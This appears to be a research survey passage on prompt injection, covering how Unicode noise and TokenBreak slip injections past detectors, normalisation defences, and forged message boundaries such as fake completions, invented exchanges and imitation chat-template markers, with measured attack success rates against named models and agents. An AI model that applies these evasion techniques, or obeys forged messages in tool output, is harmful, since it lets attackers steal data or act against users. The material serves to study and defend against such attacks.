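The first column is only roughly comparable with the others because its figures, from before alteration, come from a larger set of 650 texts that still included jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safety training). It does show that Azure Prompt Shield and ProtectAI v1 already missed many unaltered texts, so noise explains only part of their poor results. Vijil and Prompt Guard were almost perfect at first and then missed most of the altered texts. Resistance to one kind of change did not carry over to the other. Prompt Guard handled new words well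 and new characters badly, and ProtectAI v2 did the opposite.

ProtectAI v2 may seem strong partly because it tends to flag anything unusual. In tests by Hackett and colleagues, one technique, which hides text in invisible characters attached to an emoji, got every injection past every detector. With the other eleven techniques, ProtectAI v2 missed about 13% of injections on average, no more than it missed when they were unaltered. But these tests used only malicious texts, and Liu found that ProtectAI v2 often flagged harmless ones.

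Averaged over the detectors, replacing letters with digits got 81% of injections through, and randomly deleting characters got 27% through. Look-alike characters, zero-width characters, accents and full-width letters got roughly 44% to 76% through, across the injections and a separate set of 78 jailbreaks.

All these percentages measure how many injected texts pass the filter, not how many the model then obeys. Hackett and colleagues checked whether their altered prompts still worked, but they acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement.

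### TokenBreak and later repairs

A much smaller change can also make the filter and the model read the same text differently. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, added letters to certain words so that a classifier's tokeniser would divide them in the wrong places. The result depends on how the tokeniser divides words, as Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) explain in *The TokenBreak Attack*. Byte Pair Encoding (BPE) merges neighbouring characters in an order learned from frequent pairs. WordPiece works from the left and takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. Unigram compares possible divisions of the whole word and picks the most probable.

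Take a hypothetical vocabulary with "garden", "eg", "ard", "en" and all the single letters, and suppose someone mistypes "garden" as "egarden". WordPiece takes "eg" first and then has to continue with "ard" and "en", so "garden" disappears. Unigram multiplies the probabilities of the pieces:

- "e" + "garden": 0.01 × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻⁶
- "eg" + "ard" + "en": 0.0002 × 0.0002 × 0.004 = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The first division is about 31,000 times more probable, so Unigram keeps "garden" whole, and a classifier that had learned to react to that word would still do so.

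Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers for prompt injection, spam and toxic language on 1,000 samples each. Against the injection detectors, the attack succeeded in 2.09% of cases with BPE tokenizers, 11.90% with WordPiece and none with Unigram. These rates are modest, but an attacker who can try many texts may need only one to pass. In a separate demonstration with a BPE classifier, three altered prompts passed, and the target model handled them as it had the originals. Three prompts are too few to show how often altered text keeps its meaning for the target model.

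Evans and colleagues recommend classifiers with Unigram tokenisers, such as those in the DeBERTa-v3 family. This blocks TokenBreak but not all formatting noise. Hackett and colleagues got altered texts past Prompt Guard and both versions of ProtectAI, which all belong to the DeBERTa-v3 family. For classifiers already in use, Schulz and colleagues propose a translation step that first divides the text with Unigram, then converts the pieces into the classifier's own tokens. They also mention an attack by Chester that works on Unigram tokenisers and Prompt Guard 2 but often garbles the text's meaning.

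In July 2024, *The Register*, a technology news site, reported that inserting spaces could defeat Meta's safety system. Meta tried to fix this with Prompt Guard 2. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), published in April 2025, describes the new version's tokenisation step as hardened against fragmented tokens and inserted spaces. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, detection on Meta's private English test rose from 21.2% with the first version to 97.5% with the larger new model. But Meta also changed the training data, the training objective and the range of attacks the classifier covers, and it gave no separate result for altered characters, so the improvement is little evidence that the tokenisation fix works. Hackett and colleagues finished notifying developers, also in April 2025, and reported no repairs.

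### Normalisation and its limits

Normalisation rewrites a text in a standard form before the filter checks it. Suppose a manuscript contains "table of field sites" with a Cyrillic "a" in "table", two spaces after "of", the letters "fi" printed as one joined character, and a zero-width space inside "sites". A thorough procedure could clean it as follows:

1. Break compound characters into simpler ones, so that the joined "fi" becomes "f" and "i".
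2. Put any accents and other combining marks in a fixed order.
3. Recombine letters and accents wherever Unicode has a single character for the pair.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters, which mends "sites".
5. Replace look-alikes from a table, which turns the Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one.
6. Replace each run of spaces with one space.

The first three steps make up NFKC, one of four standard procedures in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). NFKC merges variants of the same abstract character. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "a", because that is a different letter that looks the same as the Latin "a". For look-alikes, a designer needs a separate table of confusable characters, which the consortium supplies with *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026).

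The order of NFKC normalization and confusables mapping can change the result. Older English printing used a long s, as in "moſs". NFKC turns this into "moss", but the confusables table maps the long s to "f", which would give "mofs", as the developer paultendo notes in *confusable detection without nfkc*. Paultendo counts 31 such conflicts in another post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

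Cleaning works very well on invisible characters. Shill and Nandi restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and the share of human texts that the log-probability detector wrongly flagged fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Collapsing extra spaces brought every detector back to at least 90% of its normal detection rate. Look-alike characters were harder to clean, though a hand-picked table of 47 pairs brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of normal. Unicode's full table removed more of the substituted characters (98% against 62%) but did not improve detection. It also changed 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the small table, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human texts.

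The consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". In a scientific manuscript, NFKC turns "10⁴ spores" into "104 spores". In code, the confusables table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase L, so two different variable names can become identical. Deleting an invisible character from one Persian word changes its meaning from "a letter" to "names of". The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another work on AI-written text, also strips accents, which turns "résumé" into "resume".

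These losses matter less if only the filter reads the normalised copy. A designer can apply the same mapping to the phrase list and compare the results, and the consortium intends mapped text for comparison, not display. The model then receives different characters from those the filter checked, so *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions, logging what normalisation removed and raising an alert when it removed control or formatting characters. This seems the best answer to the trade-off because a phrase that appears only after normalisation suggests that someone tried to hide it, while an odd character or a listed phrase alone may be innocent.

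*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising the training texts removed the altered examples its classifier could have learned from, so its final version trains on raw text and normalises only when classifying new text.

Words split by spaces are harder to repair. *All You Need is "Love"* proposed deleting every space for filters that read single characters. This rejoins "ta ble" but also creates accidental matches. For example, "suitable offer" becomes "suitableoffer", which contains "tableof".

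A filter needs a decoder rather than a lookup table to read encoded text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that one input scanner for payment agents caught look-alike characters, zero-width characters and full-width letters. It missed instructions in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits, and in the encoding used for web addresses. It caught only some of the instructions that an attacker had scattered across several fields. To handle nested encodings, the scanner would have to decode the text repeatedly until it stopped changing and check it at every level.

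## Forged message boundaries and their measured effect

Noise can hide a suspicious phrase from a filter, but an attacker who forges a message boundary may not need the phrase. The forged boundary makes the model's task look finished, so the next request seems to come from someone entitled to make it, and the attacker doesn't have to order the model to abandon its task.

Damianakis and Psounis classify forged message boundaries as structural spoofing. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas (October 2026), defines each class by the part of the text that the attacker changes, and structural spoofing changes the text's apparent source. Claiming to be the administrator in an ordinary sentence counts as social engineering, while making the same claim through an imitation system message counts as structural spoofing. The class has five techniques: plain-text delimiters, imitation template tokens, data formats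 posing as trusted configuration, fabricated dialogue and counterfeit tool results.

Attackers often use structural spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis found it in 35% of 4,663 attack texts from thirteen benchmarks, and in 76% of a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition whose entrants kept revising their attacks against a defended email assistant. Frequent use doesn't show that the technique works, since only about 2% of the distinct entries to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their goal. Only 8 of the 29 earlier classifications that Damianakis and Psounis compare have a category for structural spoofing.

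### Five forms, from a label to a full imitation

PIAtlas sorts these devices by what they imitate. The table orders the main ones by how closely they resemble a real message boundary. Placeholders are in square brackets.

| Form | Shape | PIAtlas technique | What it suggests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role label | [role name] [request] | Delimiters | The speaker has changed |
| Separator | [dividing line] [request] | Delimiters | The document has ended |
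| Fake completion | [finished answer] [request] | Fabricated dialogue | The task is done |
| Invented exchange | [question] [agreement] [request] | Fabricated dialogue | The assistant has already agreed |
| Imitation markers | [imitation end marker] [imitation start marker with role] [request] | Control tokens | The software has started a new message |

A role label is the name of a role in ordinary text, usually followed by a colon, like the labels people once typed in GPT-3 prompts. It is weak evidence of a new speaker, because interviews and plays are full of similar labels.

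A separator doesn't show who wrote the text after it, so the model has to infer this from context. Suppose the moss manuscript ends with a row of symbols and then "Please list the sites in alphabetical order." People often paste a document and type their request underneath, so this sentence looks very much like the referee's own.

Even blank space can act as a separator. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, planted instructions in retrieved text that three small open models used to answer 2,000 questions. A bare instruction succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 10.6% of cases. With escape characters, which imitate the deletion of earlier text or add blank lines, it succeeded in 88.3%. But escape characters slightly lowered the success rate against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, from 85.9% to 81.7%, so an operator can't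 assume that two versions of a model will respond to them in the same way.

In a fake completion, the attacker writes an answer to the user's request and then adds a new request. The original request then appears to have been answered, and in the dialogues the model was trained on, the user's next message usually calls for its own reply. In tests by Chen and colleagues, fake completions succeeded in 75.3% of cases against Llama 3 and 95.3% against Llama 3.1, compared with 53.4% and 91.1% for an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions. In a smaller set of 208 tests, with the injected text in the user's own input, the explicit order did better against Llama 3 (74.5% versus 64.9%), but the fake completion did slightly better against Llama 3.1 (79.8% versus 76.9%).

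Chen and colleagues also used forged exchanges as a defense. They had the application add an invented exchange after the retrieved text, in the model's real template, in which the assistant reported an attack and the user confirmed the original question. With this defense, none of the five attack types they tried succeeded in more than 0.3% of the retrieval cases. These small models apparently followed whichever invented exchange came last, regardless of who had written it.

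An invented exchange can also make an action seem already approved. If the assistant appears to have agreed to it two messages ago, refusing now would contradict its own words. PIAtlas distinguishes such a forged exchange from a sentence that merely claims the assistant agreed, which is social engineering. Attackers can also invent many short exchanges in which the assistant always complies, so that the model continues the pattern.

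Imitation markers copy the characters that the chat template puts between real messages, and an attacker can combine them with any of the other forms. Even when the software encodes these markers as ordinary text, the model may treat them as a real change of speaker.

The two remaining PIAtlas techniques, false configuration data and fake tool results, make injected text appear to come from a trusted source but don't necessarily forge a change of speaker. A publicly disclosed attack on Slack's AI assistant used a fake error message. AgentDojo's standard attack also puts its message inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model. A benchmark's standard attack may therefore already include some structural spoofing, and a comparison that treats it as plain text would understate the effect of that spoofing.

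### Why a filter for commands can miss a forged boundary

Suppose the moss manuscript ends with two sentences praising its methods, followed by the request for an alphabetical list. Neither part looks like an attack. The praise could come from a quoted review and the request from a classroom exercise. Neither part orders the model to disregard instructions, demands a score or asks for secrecy. The wording is also fluent, so its perplexity would be normal.

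The arrangement is odd because the praise reads as an answer to a question that isn't in the manuscript, and the request addresses someone who isn't reading the manuscript for its science. The praise pretends to be the assessment that the referee has just asked for, but a filter that receives only the extracted text has no access to the referee's prompt. A classifier trained mostly on commands would be unlikely to give the passage a high score.

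Chen and Yao (2024), in *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, designed one version of their attack for this situation. They appended an invented exchange to a user's prompt in three ways:

- The tailored version answered the user's actual question, then made a new request, with imitation template markers around each message.
- The general version used the same markers but replaced the answer with a stock refusal that fits any question.
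- The marker-free version kept the stock refusal and used ordinary role names, in case a filter blocked the markers.

The tests used 200 prompts on each platform, each run five times through the public ChatGPT and Qwen websites. On GPT-4o, an explicit order to ignore the previous text succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the tailored version, 89.3% for the general version and 85.3% for the marker-free version. Adding markers to the same kind of exchange therefore raised the success rate by 4.0 percentage points, and using a relevant answer raised it by another 2.7. The attacks succeeded less often on Qwen 2.5 but had the same ranking, from 69.3% for the explicit order to 84.5% for the tailored version.

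These rates come from an easy task, because Chen and Yao removed harmful requests from the test set and the attacker usually wanted only a particular sentence in the reply. The user's original question sometimes still influenced the answer. In one failed attack, the user had asked for a translation, and the model quoted the attacker's sentence and translated it. In another, the model produced the sentence but then returned to the user's sum and confirmed that 5 + 7 = 12. To illustrate how the method could be used against a grading system, Chen and Yao also describe a student who ends an essay with an invented exchange in which the grader has already awarded an A+. This example is not one of their measured results.

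### ChatInject

Agents are a harder target because the attacker usually wants an action, such as a payment, and modern agents have some training against following instructions in tool output. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested in *ChatInject* whether imitation template markers make injections against agents more effective. They wrote four versions of each injection: a single instruction and a seven-turn conversation, each with and without the markers.

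The single instruction began with an order to ignore everything earlier. The marked version kept the wording but put that order in a forged system message and the rest in a forged user message. For the longer version, GPT-4.1 wrote conversations that made the attacker's request seem necessary, broke it into harmless-looking steps and showed the assistant agreeing. Chang and colleagues checked each conversation by hand.

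The table gives the mean attack success rate across six open models: Qwen3, GPT-oss, Llama 4, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2. The AgentDojo tests covered its messaging, travel and banking applications.

| Injected text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction, plain text | 15.13% | 5.18% |
| Single instruction, imitation markers | 45.90% | 32.05% |
| Conversation, plain text | 7.72% | 19.97% |
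| Conversation, imitation markers | 52.33% | 38.97% |

On AgentDojo, forged markers made the same instruction about six times as likely to succeed. Replacing the single instruction with a conversation had a less consistent effect. Without markers, it raised success on AgentDojo but lowered it on InjecAgent. With markers, the conversation succeeded more often than the single instruction on average, but not against every model. Kimi K2 followed the marked instruction in 29.3% of AgentDojo cases and the marked conversation in 13.9%.

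The markers' effect also varied greatly between models. GPT-oss went from 0.3% to 51.4% on AgentDojo with a single instruction, while Grok-2 went from 6.1% to 19.3% and hardly changed on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the markers affect Grok-2 less because its own template has only weak role markers, so it gives imitations less authority. The models ran on hosted services, which may have encoded the imitation markers as real reserved tokens, and this could account for some of the effect.

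The attacks also disrupted the user's own task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, 50.9% with a plain injected instruction and 28.3% with a marked one. An operator might notice the failed tasks before noticing the injections.

Forged markers have to resemble the real ones in their tokens, not just in appearance. Rewriting them in look-alike characters reduced attack success against Qwen3 to the plain-text rate. Chang and colleagues found the same for GPT-oss (0.3%) and nearly the same for Llama 4 (1.5%, compared with 1.0% for plain text). Attacks on all three models still succeeded more often than plain text when a random 10% of the markers' characters were removed, replaced or supplemented. A filter that deletes exact copies of known markers would miss these altered versions, even though the models still respond to them.

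An attacker doesn't need to know the exact template. Chang and colleagues had no access to the templates of closed models, so they used templates from open models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.4% with plain text to 40.1% with the template of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open model. The rate against Grok-3 rose from 8.2% to 37.0% with Grok-2's template. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose only from 8.2% to 10.3% with the template of Google's open model Gemma 3, and five of the six other templates lowered it. Combining several templates in one injection also beat plain text on all three open models tested, so keeping the choice of model secret offers limited protection.

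The researchers looked for a cause in two models' attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. They compared the attention on the user's instruction with the attention on the attacker's. Adding markers raised the attacker's share from 47% to 54% in Qwen3 and from 49% to 68% in GPT-oss. This fits the idea that markers give a text authority, but a change in attention can accompany a change in behaviour without causing it.

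Role markers can make an injected conversation easier to detect. Chang and colleagues put two detectors, ProtectAI's classifier and the commercial Lakera Guard, in front of Qwen3 and Grok-3. Both detectors reduced the success of every version, but the plain-text conversation got through more often than the marked one. The two conversations differed only in their role markers, so the detectors were probably picking up the markers and missing much of the persuasion. Whether a closer imitation helps the attacker therefore depends on whether a filter is present, as is also true of formatting noise.

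### Comparing a forged user with a real one

ChatInject measures how much more effective injected text is with chat markers than without them, but it doesn't compare the effect of a forged message with that of a genuine one. Edelman and colleagues made that comparison using a control in which the real user sends the malicious request.

The experiment tested six commercial models, each on more than a hundred random pairs of a user's task and a malicious task from AgentDojo's office applications. In the control condition, the model finished the user's task, and then the user openly requested the malicious one. In the injection condition, the user requested only the first task, but the tool's output contained a forged continuation of the conversation: the assistant's answer, a new user message requesting the malicious task, and another tool call with its result. Because the forged text ended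 with a tool result, the genuine marker closing the real tool output also appeared to close the forged one.

They then calculated a ratio:

injection-to-control ratio = success rate when injected / success rate when the user asks

A ratio of 100% means that the forged user gets as much done as the real one.

| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
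| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

For four of the six models, forged user messages succeeded nearly as often as real ones, or slightly more often. Claude Opus 5's 103.6% is within the margin of error of 100%, so it is not evidence that the model follows forged messages more often than real ones. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted some injected requests that they would have accepted from the user, but forged messages still succeeded almost two-thirds as often as real ones.

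The ratio is a poor measure of how much harm an attack would do. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower ratio than Opus 5, yet it carried out about twice as many of the injected tasks, because it was more likely to do them whoever asked. An operator choosing a model for a mailbox should therefore compare injected rates. The ratio helps show whether a model resists an injection because it recognises who is speaking or because it would refuse the task from anyone.

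Edelman and colleagues built a simpler testbed to remove most of the second kind of resistance. It has 24 tasks in five settings: bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. The user's task and the attacker's come from the same pool, so a request to forward an email could come from either one. In every task, the model must read one tool result and then take one action, and doing nothing is never correct. Without an attack, all the models chose the right action more than 95% of the time.

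When the tool result contained the forged conversation, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 98.8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower rate doesn't show that it reliably recognises the real user, since its AgentDojo ratio was 96.3%. Opus 4.8 had the lowest AgentDojo ratio but always complied here, so its apparent ability to spot a forged user on AgentDojo may have depended on the requests there being suspicious.

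### What happens when the software escapes tool output

These experiments gave the attacker one large advantage, because nothing in the tool output was escaped. Escaping means rewriting characters that have a special function, so that a program treats them as plain content. A line break, for instance, can become a backslash followed by the letter n. An imitation of several messages may look much less convincing when it has to fit on one long line. AgentDojo normally escapes tool output by writing it in YAML, a common format for structured data. (Even without escaping, the attacker couldn't insert real reserved tokens.)

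To test this assumption, Edelman and colleagues repeated the experiment with escaping on two of the models. With YAML, GPT-5.4 still had a ratio of 86.6%, while Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack. With JSON, where the researchers escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratio was 83.6% for Opus 5 and 82.6% for GPT-5.4. The permissive assumption therefore made the attack stronger but wasn't essential to it. A developer who tested Opus 5 only with YAML would have greatly overestimated its resistance.

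### How application templates let markers through

Escaping can stop a marker only if it changes the marker's characters. Developers often build prompts from an application template, a fixed text with gaps that software fills with documents or other data. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, examined Handlebars, a web templating language that is also the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit.

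In Handlebars, double braces around a gap's name apply HTML escaping to the inserted text, and triple braces insert it unchanged. HTML escaping replaces angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters with codes, so that a web browser displays them instead of treating them as part of the page's code. It leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs alone because they can't start a command in HTML, so a role marker written with them passes through unchanged.

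Rashidi first checked, without using any model, which imitation markers survive escaping. Markers in the style of ChatML, Llama 3 and XML all depend on angle brackets, and none survived. Markdown headings, which start with hash signs, and role names followed by colons came through unchanged. Llama 2's format mixes angle and square brackets, and a third of its markers survived.

Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials, some without an injection, on four models. In each attack, a document from one of 16 scenarios told the model either to drop its task and output a code word, or to reveal a secret from the developer's instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini output the code word.

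| Marker style | Markers surviving escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Role names with colons | All | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| Llama 2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |

Escaping helped only where it changed the markers, as expected from the first check. Each percentage is based on only 48 trials, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

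In the unescaped column, the bare instruction worked in 88% of cases and the ChatML version in only 15%, even though ChatML markers imitate a real boundary much more closely. Rashidi suggests that GPT-4o mini does not treat ChatML markers inside a message as authoritative. But if the model merely ignored them, the instruction should still have worked about as often as the bare one. The developer's own instructions probably explain part of the gap. Rashidi put the whole prompt into a single user message and wrapped the developer's text in the same style of marker as the attack, so in the ChatML trials the genuine instructions had ChatML markers too. When the attacker's markers were escaped, the developer's stayed intact, and the attack's success rate stayed low, at 10%. This suggests that the markers strengthened the developer's instructions more than the attacker's.

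Across all marker styles, the model mattered much more than escaping. Escaping reduced the code-word success rate from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 never output the code word, with or without escaping. Success rates for revealing the secret were lower, and escaping changed them little. The rate fell from 35% to 29% on GPT-4.1 mini and stayed at 13% on GPT-4o mini.

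HTML escaping also leaves the injected request in place. After escaping, GPT-4o mini still obeyed 75% of the instructions with XML tags, either because it could read the escape codes or because it didn't need the tags. Escaping can make legitimate documents harder to read, since "p < 0.05" in a manuscript reaches the model with a code in place of the less-than sign.

Rashidi recommends keeping the escaped setting but neutralising the application's own markers wherever they appear in documents. This is better than relying on a rule written for web pages, though it may be too narrow, since Chang and colleagues got models to obey markers borrowed from other templates. It is also hard to apply to role names with colons, the most successful style in the table, because deleting every such label would ruin an interview transcript.

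## Reserved tokens and ordinary text that look identical

Chang and colleagues sent some of their forged markers to hosted services, where they couldn't see whether the models received reserved tokens or ordinary tokens that spell out the same markers. Both decode to the same text.

A filter that searches the text for markers therefore returns the same result in both cases. The logs don't show the difference either, because the request, the text sent to the model and the audit record all contain the same characters. An attacker who can only supply text can't control which form the model receives, because that depends on how the operator has set up the server's tokeniser.

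### What servers do by default

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, describes split_special_tokens, a setting that breaks special tokens into ordinary pieces and is off by default. In the page's example, a three-character marker for the start of a sentence becomes one token by default and three with the setting on. In Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, a comment in the sample code for an early Qwen chat model warns developers that injection prevention is now off by default.

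*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenisers of 256 popular open chat models. All of them turned a marker typed inside a message into the reserved token, and 99.6% also did so through the library's function for assembling a whole conversation. In 2024, Willison had hoped that this function would handle typed markers correctly, and asked for confirmation.

Zhan and colleagues found the same behaviour in vLLM, a common program for serving models, in both user messages and tool results. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public register of software flaws, describes a related fault. Before version 0.20.0, a text prompt that spelled out the placeholder for an image, with no image attached, could crash the vLLM server. This fault also came from treating typed characters as control tokens, though it let people disrupt a service rather than forge messages.

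The default can also cause problems for honest authors. A manuscript about chat templates might include a marker as an example, and the model would then receive a real message boundary in the middle of the referee's request.

### Same text, different tokens

To measure how much the reserved token adds to an attack, Zhan and colleagues compared prompts that were identical to the last byte but contained different tokens. They took their cases from InjecAgent (whose lead author is a different Zhan), so an attack succeeded if the agent's next step called the attacker's tool. Each forged text closed the tool's message and placed the attacker's instruction in what looked like a system message. The main conditions were:

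- Reserved: the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- Split: the same markers reach it as ordinary tokens.
- Matched: the markers stay reserved, but the software breaks up some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result.
- Plain text: ordinary role labels replace the markers, so the text differs.

The matched condition is there because splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model by itself. In every case, the matched prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split one. The identity gap is the difference between them:

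identity gap = attack success rate when matched − attack success rate when split

If anything, this understates the value of the reserved tokens. The matched prompts contain words split where the tokeniser would never split them, and any harm this does to the attack narrows the gap.

The experiment covered four open models and InjecAgent's two kinds of attack: direct harm, which tries to make the model call a harmful tool, and data stealing. Each of the eight pairings of model and attack had 400 cases, and every case ran under every condition. The researchers repeated each pairing three to five times because the serving software produced slightly different results even with random sampling turned off. They counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run.

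Against Llama 3.1 8B, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with reserved tokens and 97.8% in the matched control, so the extra tokens barely reduced its success rate. Splitting the markers lowered that rate to 39.7%, from about 391 to about 159 of 400 cases, without changing any characters. With plain role labels, the attack succeeded in 51.6% of cases, so an attacker facing a server that splits markers would have done better with plain labels.

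| Model | Attack | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
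| Seed-OSS 36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates. Only the last one is not significant.)

The matched control breaks up words at the start of the tool result, about 25 tokens before the first marker, whereas splitting disturbs the marker itself. To test whether this difference in position could explain the gap, Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens right next to the markers. The gap changed very little on most models. On Llama 3.1, placing the tokens just after the marker reduced the direct-harm gap from 58 points to 44, which is still large.

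The gap was smaller in complete AgentDojo tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B across 409 pairings of a user task with an attacker task. Attacks succeeded less often there even without splitting, so splitting had fewer successful attacks to prevent. On the banking tasks, splitting cut the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the agent completed about as many of the user's tasks as before.

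### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Splitting the markers barely protected Qwen3-8B. In the direct-harm cases, attacks with split markers succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for attacks with plain role labels. Most of the markers' effect evidently came from their text.

Zhan and colleagues checked this by capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which changes its text but not its length or token count. The success rate against Qwen3-8B fell by 39 points. On the other models, including Qwen3-32B, it rose or fell by less than 10 points.

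Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning turned off, the success rate of the split attack fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the attacks with reserved tokens did slightly better, so the identity gap widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. In a rerun that compared the two settings, the share of split cases in which the model called no tool rose from 25% with reasoning to 64% without it.

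A plausible explanation is that Qwen3-8B responds to a reserved token immediately but has to infer from ordinary text that a new message is supposed to have begun. Reasoning gives it the chance to make that inference, which in this case helps the attacker. Qwen3-32B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with the gap growing from 17.6 points to 34.7. On GLM-4.5 the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points, because the split attack rarely succeeded even with reasoning on.

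### One learned vector

A model uses a token's number to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and calculates with that vector. In 510 direct-harm cases, Zhan and colleagues left the reserved tokens in place and replaced only the vectors at their positions, so the prompt's length and the rest of its content stayed the same.

| Vector at the marker's position | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Qwen3-8B |
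|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |

One of the substitute reserved tokens normally marks the end of a text, and the other marks a call to a built-in tool. Both still worked about as well as the real role markers, so the models don't seem to need the exact marker. On Llama 3.1, an ordinary token's vector was enough, so a token's authority there doesn't depend on its being reserved. The average of the pieces did much worse, even though those pieces spell out the marker. The differences on Qwen3-8B are small, so most of the evidence here comes from one model. The experiment also involved changing vectors inside the system, which someone who can only send text cannot do.

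Reserved vectors seem to acquire this power during instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this tuning. They supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the model's logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens) for the attacker's tool and the user's. Counting successful attacks would not have worked, because untuned models don't stop at the end of a turn.

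In this test, the identity gap is how much higher the attacker's tool's logit lead over the user's tool is with reserved markers than with split markers. For Qwen3-8B, the gap rose from −0.46 before tuning to +0.68 after. Exponentiating these values shows that, compared with split markers, reserved markers multiplied the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by about 0.6 before tuning and about 2 after. The gap also rose from 0.15 to 7.82 on Qwen3-1.7B and from −2.60 to 0.33 on Seed-OSS 36B.

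In the tuning data, reserved markers appear only at genuine message boundaries, so a model can learn that their vectors reliably indicate a new message. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show which part of the tuning is responsible or rule out other cues to role, such as writing style.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In February 2026, Deng, Xiao and colleagues had already compared reserved and split role markers in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, and found that splitting them had no effect. When they split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call went from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets reduced it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on a tag-like structure, not on particular tokens.

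Zhan and colleagues reply that the measurement started too close to its ceiling to show a fall. In the same measurement on their own Qwen3-8B cases, the probability went from 99.998% to 99.860%, and before the split it exceeded 99% in all 209 cases. On Llama 3.1, where there was more room, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. But splitting the markers into single characters also lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points.

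The two Qwen3-8B results are compatible because they measure different things. For their version of the probability test, Zhan and colleagues wrote the start of a tool call for the model and checked which tool it would name. This excludes cases where the model would have made no call, and splitting the markers may well produce many of those.

Deng and colleagues also kept only cases in which their forged template worked and a plain injection failed. That choice doesn't explain the disagreement, because applying it to the later data widened the gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 points to 12.8. The ceiling explanation is convincing, but it doesn't rest on a direct replication, since Deng and colleagues found their template by automated search and Zhan and colleagues did not rerun it. Deng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, the model on which the markers' text matters most. When the tokeniser splits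 text in its usual way, their conclusion is roughly right for that model but badly wrong for Llama 3.1.

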